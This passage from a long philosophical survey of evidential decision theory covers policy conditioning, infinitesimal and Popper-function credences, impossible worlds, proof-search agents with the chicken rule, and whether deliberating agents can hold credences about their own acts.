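| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 |

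Looking and then taking one box is, in advance, as good as any other policy in the right-hand column. But once the agent has seen a million dollars in the box, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, so she would abandon the policy. Everitt and colleagues accept only policies that the agent would still want to follow at every later step. Their evidentialist therefore refuses to look, and would take both boxes if she had looked.

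They also require every action to have a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't deliberate about it. This excludes a perfect predictor, because an agent can follow the last policy in the table only if the predictor is wrong. The policy's probability is therefore proportional to the predictor's error rate. That rate cancels when we calculate the policy's value, which is $500,500 for every positive rate and undefined when the rate is zero. Moving from acts to policies therefore doesn't remove every zero probability. The agent who follows this policy is the contrary agent whom Demski's version accommodates by having the predictor forecast only her response to full boxes.

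### How to condition on a policy

It is not obvious what conditioning on a policy means. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski describes an agent who may receive $1,000 and, if she does, can choose to do an embarrassing dance that is as bad as losing $100. She gives probability 0.5 to getting no money, 0.4 to getting it and dancing, and 0.1 to getting it and not dancing. Dancing does not help her get the money, so she should plan not to dance.

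One might represent each policy by an ordinary logical conditional, such as "if I get the money, I dance". This is false only if the agent gets the money and doesn't dance, so conditioning on it removes just that possibility. The probability that she gets the money and dances becomes 0.4/0.9, and the policy is worth $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" removes the possibility that she gets the money and dances, which had probability 0.4. The probability of getting the money falls to 0.1/0.6, and the policy is worth about $167. The agent therefore plans to dance, because ruling out the more probable way of getting the money lowers the probability of getting it more.

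Scott Garrabrant's proposal, conditioning on conditionals, avoids this. It sets the probability of dancing given the money to 1 or 0 and leaves the probability of getting the money at one half. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing $500, which is the right order. But Demski points out that the method gives the wrong answer in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the policy should affect the probability of seeing a full box. If that probability stays at one half, and the agent takes the $100 whenever the large box is empty, then taking both boxes when it is full is worth $600 in advance, and taking only the large box is worth $550.

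The agent's probabilities for observations and acts don't distinguish the two problems. Demski therefore adds facts about what the agent's program would do if it received a given input. These facts are correlated with the money in the transparent Newcomb problem, because the predictor checks them, but not in the dance problem. With this addition, the agent gets both problems right. Demski admits that this doesn't explain where the agent's beliefs about these correlations come from, and that these beliefs are almost as mysterious as the conditional probabilities they replace.

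Evaluating policies also doesn't help an agent who is certain which policy she has. If she is certain that she would take both boxes when they are full, the policy of taking only one has probability zero, so its value is undefined. This is the five-and-ten problem with policies in place of acts.

An agent who plans without end faces a further difficulty. Everitt and colleagues note that policies with an infinite lifetime typically have probability zero, so they consider only agents with a fixed, finite lifetime. Suppose that at every step the agent's model of the world leaves at least a 1% chance that she will depart from a given policy. The chance that she follows it for 100 steps is then at most 37%, for 1,000 steps at most about 0.004%, and forever zero. This uncertainty lets her condition on each single action, but because it gives the whole infinite policy probability zero, she can condition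 on that policy only by using infinitesimals, basic conditional probabilities or limits.

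## Whether infinitesimal credences exist and can be specified

An agent who gives an infinitesimal probability to an act, or to a policy she would follow forever, can keep using the ratio formula. This helps only if she can have such a credence. Some fact about her would have to make it true that her credence in taking the $10 is ε rather than zero or one in a trillion.

### What betting could reveal

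The usual way to measure a credence is to see what the agent would pay for a bet. Suppose a ticket wins a prize if a dart hits the exact centre of a target, and the agent cares only about money. If her credence is one in a trillion, she should pay a cent for the ticket once the prize exceeds $10 billion. If it is infinitesimal, she shouldn't pay a cent for the ticket, whatever the finite prize. Large enough prizes would therefore distinguish an infinitesimal credence from a small real one.

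Betting prices wouldn't distinguish an infinitesimal credence from zero, because an agent with either credence won't pay even a cent for a ticket. Easwaran points out that if the credence is infinitesimal, no price in real money is exactly fair, since every positive price is too high and a price of zero is too low. But an agent with a credence of zero can also accept a free ticket, because she might win and can't lose.

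Easwaran concludes that numerical credences alone needn't settle which of two events an agent finds more likely. He suggests that an event can also rank above another if it includes the other, or if it is more likely given that one of them happens. Both rules rank the dart's hitting the centre above a contradiction, even if both events have a credence of zero. Thong's *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (2023) offers a counterexample to these proposals and to similar ones by Hájek and Bruno de Finetti. Thong grants that they rank possible events above impossible ones, but argues that they fail in other cases.

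Ties between bets give better evidence of infinitesimal credences. In Halpern's example, an agent chooses between a bet on state one and a bet on state two, and thinks state one is infinitesimally more likely. She prefers the bet on state one when the payoffs are equal, but any increase in the payoff on state two would reverse her preference. Neither bet pays in every state where the other pays, so she can't justify her preference by saying that she might win and can't lose.

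Even this pattern is inconclusive. If the smallest raise on offer is a tenth of a cent, an agent whose credence in state one is 0.5001 makes the same choices. A football fan who thinks the teams are evenly matched, but would rather bet on her own when the money is equal, does too. Statistics don't settle the question either. As Hájek notes, relative frequencies are never infinitesimal, even in the long run, so anyone who identifies objective chances with frequencies must reject infinitesimal chances.

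### Which infinitesimal is it?

Hájek objects that nobody who assigns an infinitesimal probability can say which number it is. He calls such assignments "ineffable". The construction of the hyperreals from sequences needs an ultrafilter, a rule that sorts sets of positions in the sequences into large and negligible ones. Hájek thinks nobody can fully specify this rule, because they would have to settle how it sorts the odd numbers, the primes and every other infinite set.

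The choice of ultrafilter can affect a decision. When Eve considered taking $100 at the risk of a cosmic ray, one sequence of error chances gave no limit, because the value of taking the money approached $100 at odd positions and −$900 at even ones. If we treat the same sequences as hyperreal numbers, the value exists and is infinitely close to $100 if the odd positions form a large set under the ultrafilter, or to −$900 if the even ones do. Whether Eve should take the $100 then depends on a choice about sets of whole numbers that has nothing to do with her. With steadier sequences, such as 1/n for one kind of error and 1/n² for the other, every ultrafilter gives the same answer.

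In *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, Pruss (2018) thinks Hájek's argument fails as it stands. Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah showed in 2004 how to define a particular system of hyperreals, and for all we know someone could also specify particular infinitesimals within such a system. But Pruss believes the central objection still holds. He proves that we can replace any regular assignment of infinitesimal probabilities with another that has the same intuitive features but different infinitesimals.

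One way to do this is to split every probability into its standard part and an infinitesimal remainder, and multiply all the remainders by the same positive real number. In the example of the two bills, the $10 was worth $9 when slips had probability 99ε and malfunctions ε. Multiplying by 1,000 turns these probabilities into 99,000ε and 1,000ε, and the $10 is still worth $9. In general, the new probabilities still add up correctly and rank events in the same order, and no conditional probability changes by more than an infinitesimal.

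A defender might object that multiplying infinitesimal probabilities by 1,000 doesn't preserve independence. If two players slip independently with probability ε each, both slip with probability ε². After the change, each slips with probability 1,000ε, but both slip with probability 1,000ε², when independence requires 1,000,000ε². Pruss has a second result, for suitably rich systems of hyperreals, in which the change to the probabilities preserves products as well. In Hammond's ratios of polynomials, for example, replacing ε with 2ε throughout turns ε² into 4ε² and preserves every sum, product and comparison. As long as the payoffs are real numbers, EDT then ranks all the acts as it did before, including those whose values differ only infinitesimally. The agent's choices therefore can't show whether her credence was ε or 2ε.

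In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) give the fullest defence of infinitesimals. Their theory assigns a probability to every set of possibilities, and a positive one to every non-empty set. To apply it, someone has to list the possibilities, weight them and choose an ultrafilter. They admit that it is hard to see what could favour one ultrafilter over the others. But they reply that the standard theory involves an arbitrary choice too, because when there are uncountably many possibilities, someone has to decide which sets get probabilities.

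They also cite an example by the philosopher Philip Kremer. In a fair lottery on the whole numbers, there is a set of tickets whose probability can be any fraction between 0 and 1, depending on the ultrafilter. Kremer suggests that this indeterminacy may be a feature of the theory, since we have no clear intuition about how likely that set is to win. This is reasonable for such an unusual set of tickets, but it would be less satisfying to Eve, because she has to choose between two bills.

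### An endless run of heads

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that some possible events have a probability of exactly zero even if we allow infinitesimals. Easwaran presents the argument with two fair coins, each tossed once per second forever. The first coin's tosses start at second 1, and the second coin's start at second 2. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.

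If x is the probability that the first coin always lands heads, then the probability that it lands heads on every toss after its first is 2x, since this leaves out one toss, which has a 1/2 probability of landing heads. The second coin is tossed at the same moments as these later tosses, so its probability of always landing heads also seems to be 2x. But the second coin goes through the same kind of endless sequence as the first, only a second later, so its probability of always landing heads should be x. Hence x = 2x, so x is zero. Using hyperreals doesn't avoid this conclusion, because they obey ordinary algebra.

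Ruth Weintraub, replying to Williamson, denied that the two complete sequences must be equally probable. Benci and colleagues think this reply is right but incomplete, and they use an infinite lottery to explain what is missing. Suppose each ticket has a chance of 1/α, where α is an infinite number, and someone removes one ticket. Each of the others should then have a slightly better chance, 1/(α − 1). But if we relabel the remaining tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on, the lottery looks just like the original, which suggests that each chance is still 1/α. They answer that probabilities make sense only relative to a fixed set of possibilities. To compare the lottery before and after the removal, we have to keep the original labels, which gives 1/(α − 1). Relabelling starts a new model, and we can't equate its probabilities with those of the old one. They think Williamson makes the same mistake when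 he treats a sequence that starts at the second toss as if it started at the first.

This answer is consistent, but it means that two physically similar processes can get different probabilities because of where they fall in the model, which many people would find odd. Easwaran prefers to say that the coins' endless runs of heads all have credence zero, and that we have no clear sense of which coin is more likely to produce one.

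He also argues that every infinitesimal is too small to be the probability of an endless run of heads. Imagine that the tosses continue past all the ordinary whole numbers, up to some infinite number N. A run of heads as far as N includes the ordinary endless run, so the ordinary run must be at least as probable, and the longer one seems to have probability 1/2^N. For any infinitesimal we name, we can find an infinite N that makes 1/2^N larger. The ordinary run is therefore more probable than every infinitesimal and less probable than every positive real number, so no number can be its probability. Benci and colleagues reply that 1/2^N comes from a different theory, which can't assign a probability to the ordinary run. Their own theory covers both runs and gives the longer one a probability below 1/2^N.

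An evidentialist can mostly ignore this dispute when she chooses between two bills. It matters if she evaluates policies that last forever, because her probability of always following one can be like the probability of an endless run of heads. If Williamson is right, that probability is zero and the ratio formula leaves the policy's value undefined, whereas if Benci and colleagues are right, it is infinitesimal. She doesn't need to know which infinitesimal it is, since a change of scale cancels in the ratio, but she must use the same model for all the policies she compares.

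### What in an agent could be infinitesimal

Easwaran's main argument starts from the assumptions that a complete physical description of the world determines an agent's credence in a given proposition, and that all physical quantities, such as distances and voltages, have real-number values. It follows that some function takes real numbers as inputs and outputs the agent's credence. If that credence is infinitesimal, the function has to turn real numbers into a hyperreal one.

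Mathematicians can prove that credence functions with infinitesimal values exist, but only with the axiom of choice, which lets them pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. The other standard axioms, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, don't settle the matter. Given any infinitesimal hyperreal, one can define a set of real numbers so irregular that it has no length. Robert Solovay and Hugh Woodin showed, on certain assumptions about very large infinite sets, that the other axioms are consistent with the claim that no such set exists.

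Easwaran finds it incredible that the relation between brains and beliefs is this complex. Many philosophers think that a computer could simulate any mental process, and some think it could simulate any physical one. Even the processes that critics have proposed as exceptions are far too simple to need the axiom of choice. He concludes that physical agents don't have hyperreal credences in ordinary propositions, meaning those we can express without mentioning hyperreals.

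Easwaran argues that hyperreal credences can't be defended by saying that decision theory is about ideally rational agents, who needn't resemble us. The usual idealizations remove a limitation, just as imagining a surface without friction does in physics. We can make sense of an agent who gets closer and closer to perfect logic. Hyperreal credences would instead add a structure that no physical agent has to any degree.

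Another response is to question whether physical quantities must be real numbers. Easwaran accepts that if voltages could be hyperreal, so could a credence that depended on the voltage across a neuron. Pruss has argued against infinitesimal probabilities for our world, but in *Hyperreal worlds* (2025) he thinks there could be a world whose laws use hyperreal numbers where ours use real ones, and that chances there would be hyperreal too. Even in that world, some possible events could have probability zero. A dartboard there would have many more points than one in ours, and the probability of hitting a particular point could again be zero. Pruss adds that if nothing can have infinitely many causes, such a world must have a finite future, because an infinite future would include days with infinitely many days before them.

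### Choosing among a few acts

Hammond's ratios of polynomials in ε are enough for an evidentialist with a short list of options, and unlike the full system of hyperreals, they require no ultrafilter. The polynomial 3ε − 1000ε² is the list of coefficients 0, 3, −1000. A computer can store such lists, add and multiply them, and tell which of two is larger by comparing the first entries that differ. The list 0, 1 specifies which number ε is, so Hájek's objection doesn't apply here. Easwaran's argument from complexity doesn't apply either, because he directs it only at Robinson's hyperreals and says that lexicographic probabilities avoid it.

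Pruss's point still applies, since the agent could use 2ε instead of ε throughout. But this makes no difference to any act, so it is a problem only for someone who believes there is a fact about which is her real credence. An evidentialist should worry about arbitrariness in the ratios, such as the ratio of slips to malfunctions, and she couldn't find the right ratio by adopting a better number system.

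This also suggests what could make a credence infinitesimal. Suppose a program stores each probability as a list of coefficients and uses the later entries only when the first ones leave a tie or give 0/0. We could describe the program as having either infinitesimal credences or lexicographic probabilities, and it would do the same thing either way. Easwaran regards the choice between such descriptions as largely one of terminology. The program's credence in taking the $10 is zero if we count only the first entry, and infinitesimal if we count the later entries too.

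In *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT (part 1)*, Demski used hyperreal probabilities to interpret Taylor's theory of limits. One commenter replied that when infinitesimal probabilities come up, something has probably gone wrong with the model. He thought people choose hyperreals because they have heard of them, without asking what they need a number system to do. Infinitesimals also interfere with limits, which probability theory needs to define integrals. If the number system contains an infinitesimal, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on no longer approaches 0, because every term stays above the infinitesimal. Another commenter recommended the surreal numbers, a still larger system that requires no ultrafilter, but the first answered that limits work even worse there. He suggested that plain sequences of real numbers might be all Demski needed.

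The complaint about integrals has force when the agent can press a button at any instant in a minute, but little in the case of the two bills, where calculating a value means adding up a few terms. Still, the advice to choose a number system for the job is sound. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had sketched a suitable one by 1960, before Robinson's hyperreals were available. In Carnap's system, a larger infinitesimal absorbs a smaller one. If a malfunction is infinitely less probable than a slip, then the probability of one or the other is exactly the probability of a slip, and the malfunction's share is exactly zero. The $10 is then worth exactly $10, without the infinitesimal deduction that the hyperreals require. Carnap never completed the system, and Douglas Hoover later showed that two of its proposed axioms were inconsistent with the rest.

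An evidentialist can also use ε without believing that anyone's credence is infinitesimal. Easwaran does not object to this, and he cites Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, who compare their use of hyperreals to the use of imaginary numbers in proving theorems about real numbers. On one such reading, ε abbreviates a comparison, so giving slips probability ε and malfunctions ε² means being virtually certain that, if one of them happens, it is a slip. On another, ε abbreviates a sequence of small real probabilities, as in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, and the agent's credence in the act is the sequence's limit, zero.

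On these two readings, an act can lack a value that it would have with hyperreals. In Eve's alternating sequence, slips are sometimes much likelier than cosmic rays and sometimes much less likely. Someone who reads ε as a limit must say that the sequence doesn't determine what the $100 is worth, and someone who reads it as a comparison must say that Eve hasn't yet decided which kind of error she thinks likelier. With hyperreals the $100 always has a value, but only because the choice of ultrafilter determines which kind of error counts as likelier.

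## What kind of world the condition describes

Infinitesimals let an agent assign a tiny credence to an act she rejects, but they don't determine what the world would be like if she performed it. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code, there may be no possible world in which it performs the act. In that case neither infinitesimals nor Popper functions can give the act a usable value.

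### Three ways of ruling out an act

"I will not do A" can mean three different things. A may simply have probability zero, like pressing a button at one exact instant in the next minute. Nothing the agent knows conflicts with her pressing it then. Or A may conflict with what she knows, as when a predictor she takes to be infallible has announced that she will do something else. She does A in some possible worlds, but in those worlds the predictor made a different announcement or was wrong. Finally, A may be logically impossible given the agent's program. Here is a program of this kind:

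> If 10 is greater than 5, take the $10 bill. Otherwise, take the $5 bill.

This program outputs "$5" only if 10 isn't greater than 5, which is true in no possible world. An agent that knows this is its code and reasons perfectly is as sure of the output as of the arithmetic. The same applies to any deterministic program that eventually stops, including one that calculates expected utilities before it chooses.

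It is impossible for the agent's code, running correctly, to output "$5". The agent could still physically take the $5 bill, or could have been running other code, but both possibilities conflict with what it knows. An evidentialist agent uses credences that reflect everything it knows. If it supposes that it takes the $5 while still believing that it has this code and is working correctly, it supposes a contradiction.

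An ordinary probability function assigns A probability zero in all three cases. Morgan objects in *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change* that such functions can't distinguish what is merely true from what is necessarily true, and that infinitesimals don't solve this problem. Conditional probabilities can make the distinction. With a Popper function, an agent can be certain that she won't do A and still have sensible opinions about what happens if she does, provided that A is possible.

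### Why the standard devices fail

Let F be the sentence "this program outputs '$5'". A perfect reasoner gives "not F" probability 1, because "not F" is a truth of arithmetic. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so F gets exactly zero, not an infinitesimal ε. Regularity allows this, because it requires positive probability only for propositions that are true in some possible world. The ratio formula for probabilities conditional on F therefore gives 0/0 in the hyperreal numbers, as it does in the reals.

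A Popper function assigns every proposition probability 1 given F, so these probabilities are useless. F has probability 1 given itself, and "not F" has probability 1 given anything, including F, so the two add up to 2. By the axioms in *Popper Functions* (Koons 2025), the probabilities of a proposition and its negation given any condition must add up to 1, unless every proposition has probability 1 given that condition.

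The act's expected value is then a meaningless sum, as it was for the abnormal conditions Makinson described. It depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the agent also distinguishes whether a coin in another room lands heads, there are twice as many states, each with probability 1, so the value of taking the $5 doubles.

Taking a limit over agents that sometimes output "$5" doesn't help either, because those agents can't be running this code. Taylor's construction avoids this problem because her agent consults an oracle whose answers come from a random draw. That agent can give either output, even one with probability zero.

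### Giving up a belief about oneself

To evaluate the $5, the agent has to suspend something it knows. It has several options:

| What replaces the missing world | Why the agent takes the $5 there | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or malfunction | The code outputs "$10", but the hand takes the $5 | The belief that it is working properly |
| A different program | Its code isn't what it thought | The belief about its code |
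| An impossible world | The same code outputs "$5" | Some law of logic or arithmetic |
| A model of arithmetic with a false statement | The agent reacts to a "proof" that doesn't really exist | The truth of arithmetic, though not its axioms |
| Uncertainty about mathematics | For all it has worked out, the code outputs "$5" | Perfect reasoning |

Explaining the act as a slip or malfunction requires no change to logic, but it brings back the cosmic-ray problem, in which an act looks bad because only a damaged agent would perform it.

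Taylor prefers to change the program. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she imagines a robot that learns its code, does X, and later runs the code and finds that it outputs X. The robot still thinks it could have done Y. Taylor argues that if it had done Y, it would have had different code and would have seen that code when it looked. This removes the contradiction but has two drawbacks. What the robot sees now depends on its whole policy, including what it does later, and supposing a different act means supposing that its programmers wrote different code.

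An evidentialist may find this natural, since taking the worse bill would be good evidence that she had misread her own code. But one reader objected that the worlds in which the programmers wrote something else may differ from ours in irrelevant ways. Suppose the agent has learned from long experience that the left path pays 10 and the right path pays 5. If the right path pays 100 in a tenth of the worlds where its code would choose right, and 5 in the others, going right is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. The agent would then go right because of a reward that exists only in worlds unlike its own. Taylor replied that it would be stranger to suppose that a program which really maximizes had picked the worse path. Taylor may be right, but that doesn't make 14.5 a good guide to action.

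### Impossible worlds

Another option is to keep the code and suspend logic. Philosophers who believe in impossible worlds think of them as ways things could not have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) motivates them with the sentence "If Hobbes had squared the circle, then mathematicians would have been amazed." This seems true, and its opposite, that they would not have been amazed, seems false. But on the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, such a sentence is true if the second part holds in the closest possible worlds where the first part does. Hobbes squares the circle in no possible world, so both sentences come out true. The same account makes it true that the agent would get $5 if its code output "$5", and also true that it would get a million.

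Accepting impossible worlds doesn't require believing that they are as concrete as our own, as Takashi Yagisawa once did. Others treat them as inconsistent sets of sentences or as a useful fiction. An agent choosing between bills could manage with an inconsistent set of sentences.

Deciding which impossible worlds to consider is harder, since in one the $5 bill pays $5 and in another it pays a million. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, use impossible worlds to repair causal decision theory when laws of nature determine the agent's act. They propose that, other things being equal, a world is closer to ours the fewer impossible things happen in it. The world where the bill pays $5 is then closer, because paying a million would be a further impossibility.

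But the rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose a predictor runs a differently written program that provably always gives the same output as the agent's. If we then assume that the agent's code outputs "$5", we can keep either the fact that the predictor's program outputs "$10" or the fact that the two outputs match. Either choice makes one more truth of arithmetic false. In Newcomb's problem, which fact we keep would determine whether the agent one-boxes.

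An evidentialist needs probabilities as well as a ranking of worlds. She could assign some credence to impossible worlds and use the ratio formula. But she would then be less than certain of some truths of arithmetic, and her credences would look the same as those of someone who hadn't finished the calculation.

### Why decision theory might need impossible suppositions

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a full account of good decisions requires reasoning from impossible suppositions. A deterministic procedure will select exactly one act, but to call that act the best, we have to say what would have happened if the procedure had selected another.

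Their other reason is that identical programs must produce identical outputs. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Meulemans and colleagues' example. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causalist who thinks the other copy will cooperate with probability p values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so she defects. Her calculation includes cases where the copies act differently, which can't happen. Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to suppose instead that the program itself outputs "cooperate" or "defect", which changes both copies at once, although one of these suppositions must be impossible.

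An ordinary evidentialist also cooperates here if she is unsure what the program does. She has to suppose something impossible only when she knows what it does.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that people seem able to reason this way. P = NP is the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and the description would seem just as sensible after someone proved the conjecture false.

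### A graph of programs

Their first attempt adapts the diagrams that causalists use to show what influences what. They add a node for the agent's program, with arrows to every place where the program runs. To evaluate an act, they set the node to that act and follow the arrows.

Drawing the diagram is difficult because someone has to recognize that two machines run the same program, even if one version is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Partial copies are harder still. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but one can calculate this only after identifying the 80% link. Nobody has given a general rule for how changing one program's output should affect the output of another program that resembles it but doesn't refer to it.

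### Searching for proofs

Their second attempt, which builds on Slepnev's work, needs no diagram. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for an act and a proof that the outcome follows if the agent's program outputs that act. It recommends the first act for which it finds a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

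In the dilemma between copies, the procedure finds no proof that either act yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it recommends cooperating. No one has to specify where the copies are, because the proof accounts for them. However, the procedure cannot handle chance, and it needs an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists.

The procedure can also fail badly when it evaluates another program. Suppose High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1, and the program always outputs "Low". It can be proved that the program doesn't output "Med", so it can also be proved that if it outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

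When the procedure evaluates itself, empty proofs can't lead it to a worse result, assuming that arithmetic proves no falsehoods. If there were a proof that it won't recommend some act, there would also be an empty proof that this act leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then recommend either that act, which would make the first proof's conclusion false, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome.

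Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) obtains similar protection for an agent that compares acts. The agent first applies a proof-based form of the chicken rule from Troll Bridge, taking any act that it can prove it won't take. In Newcomb's problem, there is a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If there were also a proof that it yields $42, the two together would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, which would make the proved statement false. Since arithmetic proves no falsehoods, the agent finds only the correct values.

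In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies simple agents that know the order in which they look for proofs. He shows that such an agent can be sure of the best result only if, for every act, it first looks for a proof of the highest possible payoff. Searching in this order has the same effect as the chicken rule. He still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack that prevents one contradiction without explaining how to construct the situation in which the agent acts differently.

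### Worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent

Logic supplies a kind of world in which Slepnev's agent takes an action it won't actually take. Suppose the agent chooses between the $5 and $10 bills and its chicken rule checks the $5 first. It will take the $10, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it won't take the $5, so the axioms are consistent with its taking the $5. Every consistent set of axioms has a model, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold, so there is a model in which the agent takes the $5. Besides the ordinary whole numbers, this model contains numbers larger than all of them.

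In this model, the agent takes the $5 because of the chicken rule. One of the extra numbers encodes a "proof" that it won't take the $5, with infinitely many steps, so no one could write it down. Arithmetic also proves that if such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5. So according to the model, there are proofs both that the agent takes the $5 and that it doesn't, which makes arithmetic inconsistent. The model itself contains no contradiction. It satisfies every axiom of arithmetic, along with the false statement that those axioms are inconsistent. Such a model can exist because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency.

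No model of this kind exists for the short program that compares 10 with 5. Peano arithmetic proves that 10 is greater than 5, so the program outputs "$10" in every model.

In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the strange world doesn't matter, since the $5 bill still pays $5 there. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem where it does. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and Act 2 pays 5. The agent takes Act 1 only if there is a proof that Act 1 pays 10.

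Suppose the agent takes Act 1. Then there is a proof that Act 1 pays 10. Arithmetic can prove that this proof exists and that the agent therefore takes Act 1, so it can also prove that the payoff is 10 and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so Act 1 pays nothing. This proves that the agent gets nothing if it takes Act 1, so it takes Act 2.

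Yet Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it seems the agent would have received 10 for Act 1. An evidentialist who spread her credence over models of arithmetic would make the same mistake, because arithmetic is inconsistent in every model where the agent takes Act 1. As with the cosmic ray, she would undervalue an act because of what would have to be true for the agent to perform it.

The example also counts against a popular way of separating real consequences from empty ones, which is to reject a conditional if its easiest proof relies on the "if" part being false. The proof about Act 1 never uses the fact that the agent takes Act 2.

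### Do real agents know themselves this well?

One can reply that no real agent is a perfect reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein note that someone can know the laws of logic and a program's code without knowing the program's output. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't worked out what its code does and thinks both choices are equally likely, while the predictor has run the same code. The ratio formula then gives each choice the value it has with any infallible predictor.

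In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein thought that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed. Logical induction has since provided a way to assign the credences, but it doesn't ensure that an agent learns the right values for acts it never takes, as Demski found with the transparent boxes.

Some writers reject impossible suppositions altogether. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* argues that, given perfect knowledge of a situation, the only thing that could happen is what does happen, so we should consider what the agent knows instead. Taylor describes a similar view, on which there is no fact about what would have happened otherwise, only several acts that the agent can't yet rule out. This approach suits EDT well because EDT requires only the agent's credences.

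But an agent can't always rely on being ignorant of its own act. It is easy to see that 10 is greater than 5, and an agent that works out its act too early faces the five-and-ten problem again. Benson-Tilsen notes that even in a probabilistic setting, the chicken rule may leave the rejected act with only an infinitesimal probability. An agent could also lose its ability to compare acts by becoming better at mathematics, much as the agent with rare slips made worse choices as it became more reliable.

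A designer can reduce this danger by having the agent compare its acts before it tries to predict itself. The agent then has its values when it needs them, so it doesn't matter that they become undefined afterwards. This doesn't help a designer who has already run the code and wants to know whether the agent chose well. As Taylor points out, two observers who know different amounts about a program may disagree about whether its act was good, and on the view that only ignorance makes other acts possible, neither is wrong.

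## Whether a deliberating agent has credences about her own acts

Some philosophers think that an agent can't predict her own act before she has finished comparing her options. On their view, she has no credence at all in any of her options while she is deliberating, so she can't have a credence of zero in one of them. Isaac Levi summed this up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

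In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two theses about a deliberating agent. The weak thesis is that she assigns none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

The weak thesis excludes the zeros by restricting what counts as an option, so EDT can keep the ratio formula. But if an agent is certain that she will take the $5, the weak thesis implies that she is no longer choosing between two bills, even though the $10 bill is within her reach. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also thinks that Rabinowicz's wording is too strong. He requires only that each option be compatible with everything the agent fully believes, and an option can meet this condition and still have probability zero, such as pressing a button at one exact instant. Levi's weak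 thesis therefore leaves some of the zeros in place, and only the strong thesis removes them all.

### The case against credences in one's options

Wolfgang Spohn gave two arguments for the strong thesis in 1977. One is that credences in acts don't affect which act an agent chooses, because she chooses the one she likes most, however probable she considers it. We attribute credences to people to explain their choices and preferences, and Spohn thinks we could not infer from either how probable an agent considers her own act. He concludes that a model of her decision should leave this probability out.

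Spohn's other argument is about bets. In Rabinowicz's illustration of it, a diner prefers white wine to red and would need to gain more than $4 to change her mind. She would buy a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red, because she could order red and gain $5. She would turn down a ticket that costs $4 and pays $6, because it would gain her only $2. Both tickets cost two thirds of the prize, so she should treat them alike if her bets reflect her credence that she will order red, but her choices depend only on the size of the gain.

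Levi's betting argument, which he published in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) and restated in 2007, concludes that the price of such a ticket collapses to one extreme or the other. Applied to the two bills, its premises are:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true.
2. She controls whether a ticket on her own act wins, since she can combine buying or refusing the ticket with either act.
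3. She chooses the combination that she likes best.

Suppose the ticket costs c dollars and pays $1 if she takes the $10 bill. Her four combinations are worth:

| | Takes the $10 | Takes the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | 11 − c | 5 − c |
| Refuses the ticket | 10 | 5 |

At any price below $1, she does best by buying the ticket and taking the $10, and at $1 this ties with taking the $10 without the ticket. Her fair price is therefore $1, and by the first premise she is certain that she will take the $10. A ticket on taking the $5 is worth nothing to her, because she would have to give up $5 to win $1. Levi stresses that the fair price of the first ticket is exactly $1, not $1 less an infinitesimal, so she can't keep an infinitesimal credence in taking the $5.

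These credences leave V($5) undefined. But Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for an agent who is certain that she won't perform it. Only the best acts would then be options, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Since they must sometimes rule something out, he concludes that she should have no credences in her options. He says that such credences are useless if she can't use them to calculate expected values, not that they are incoherent.

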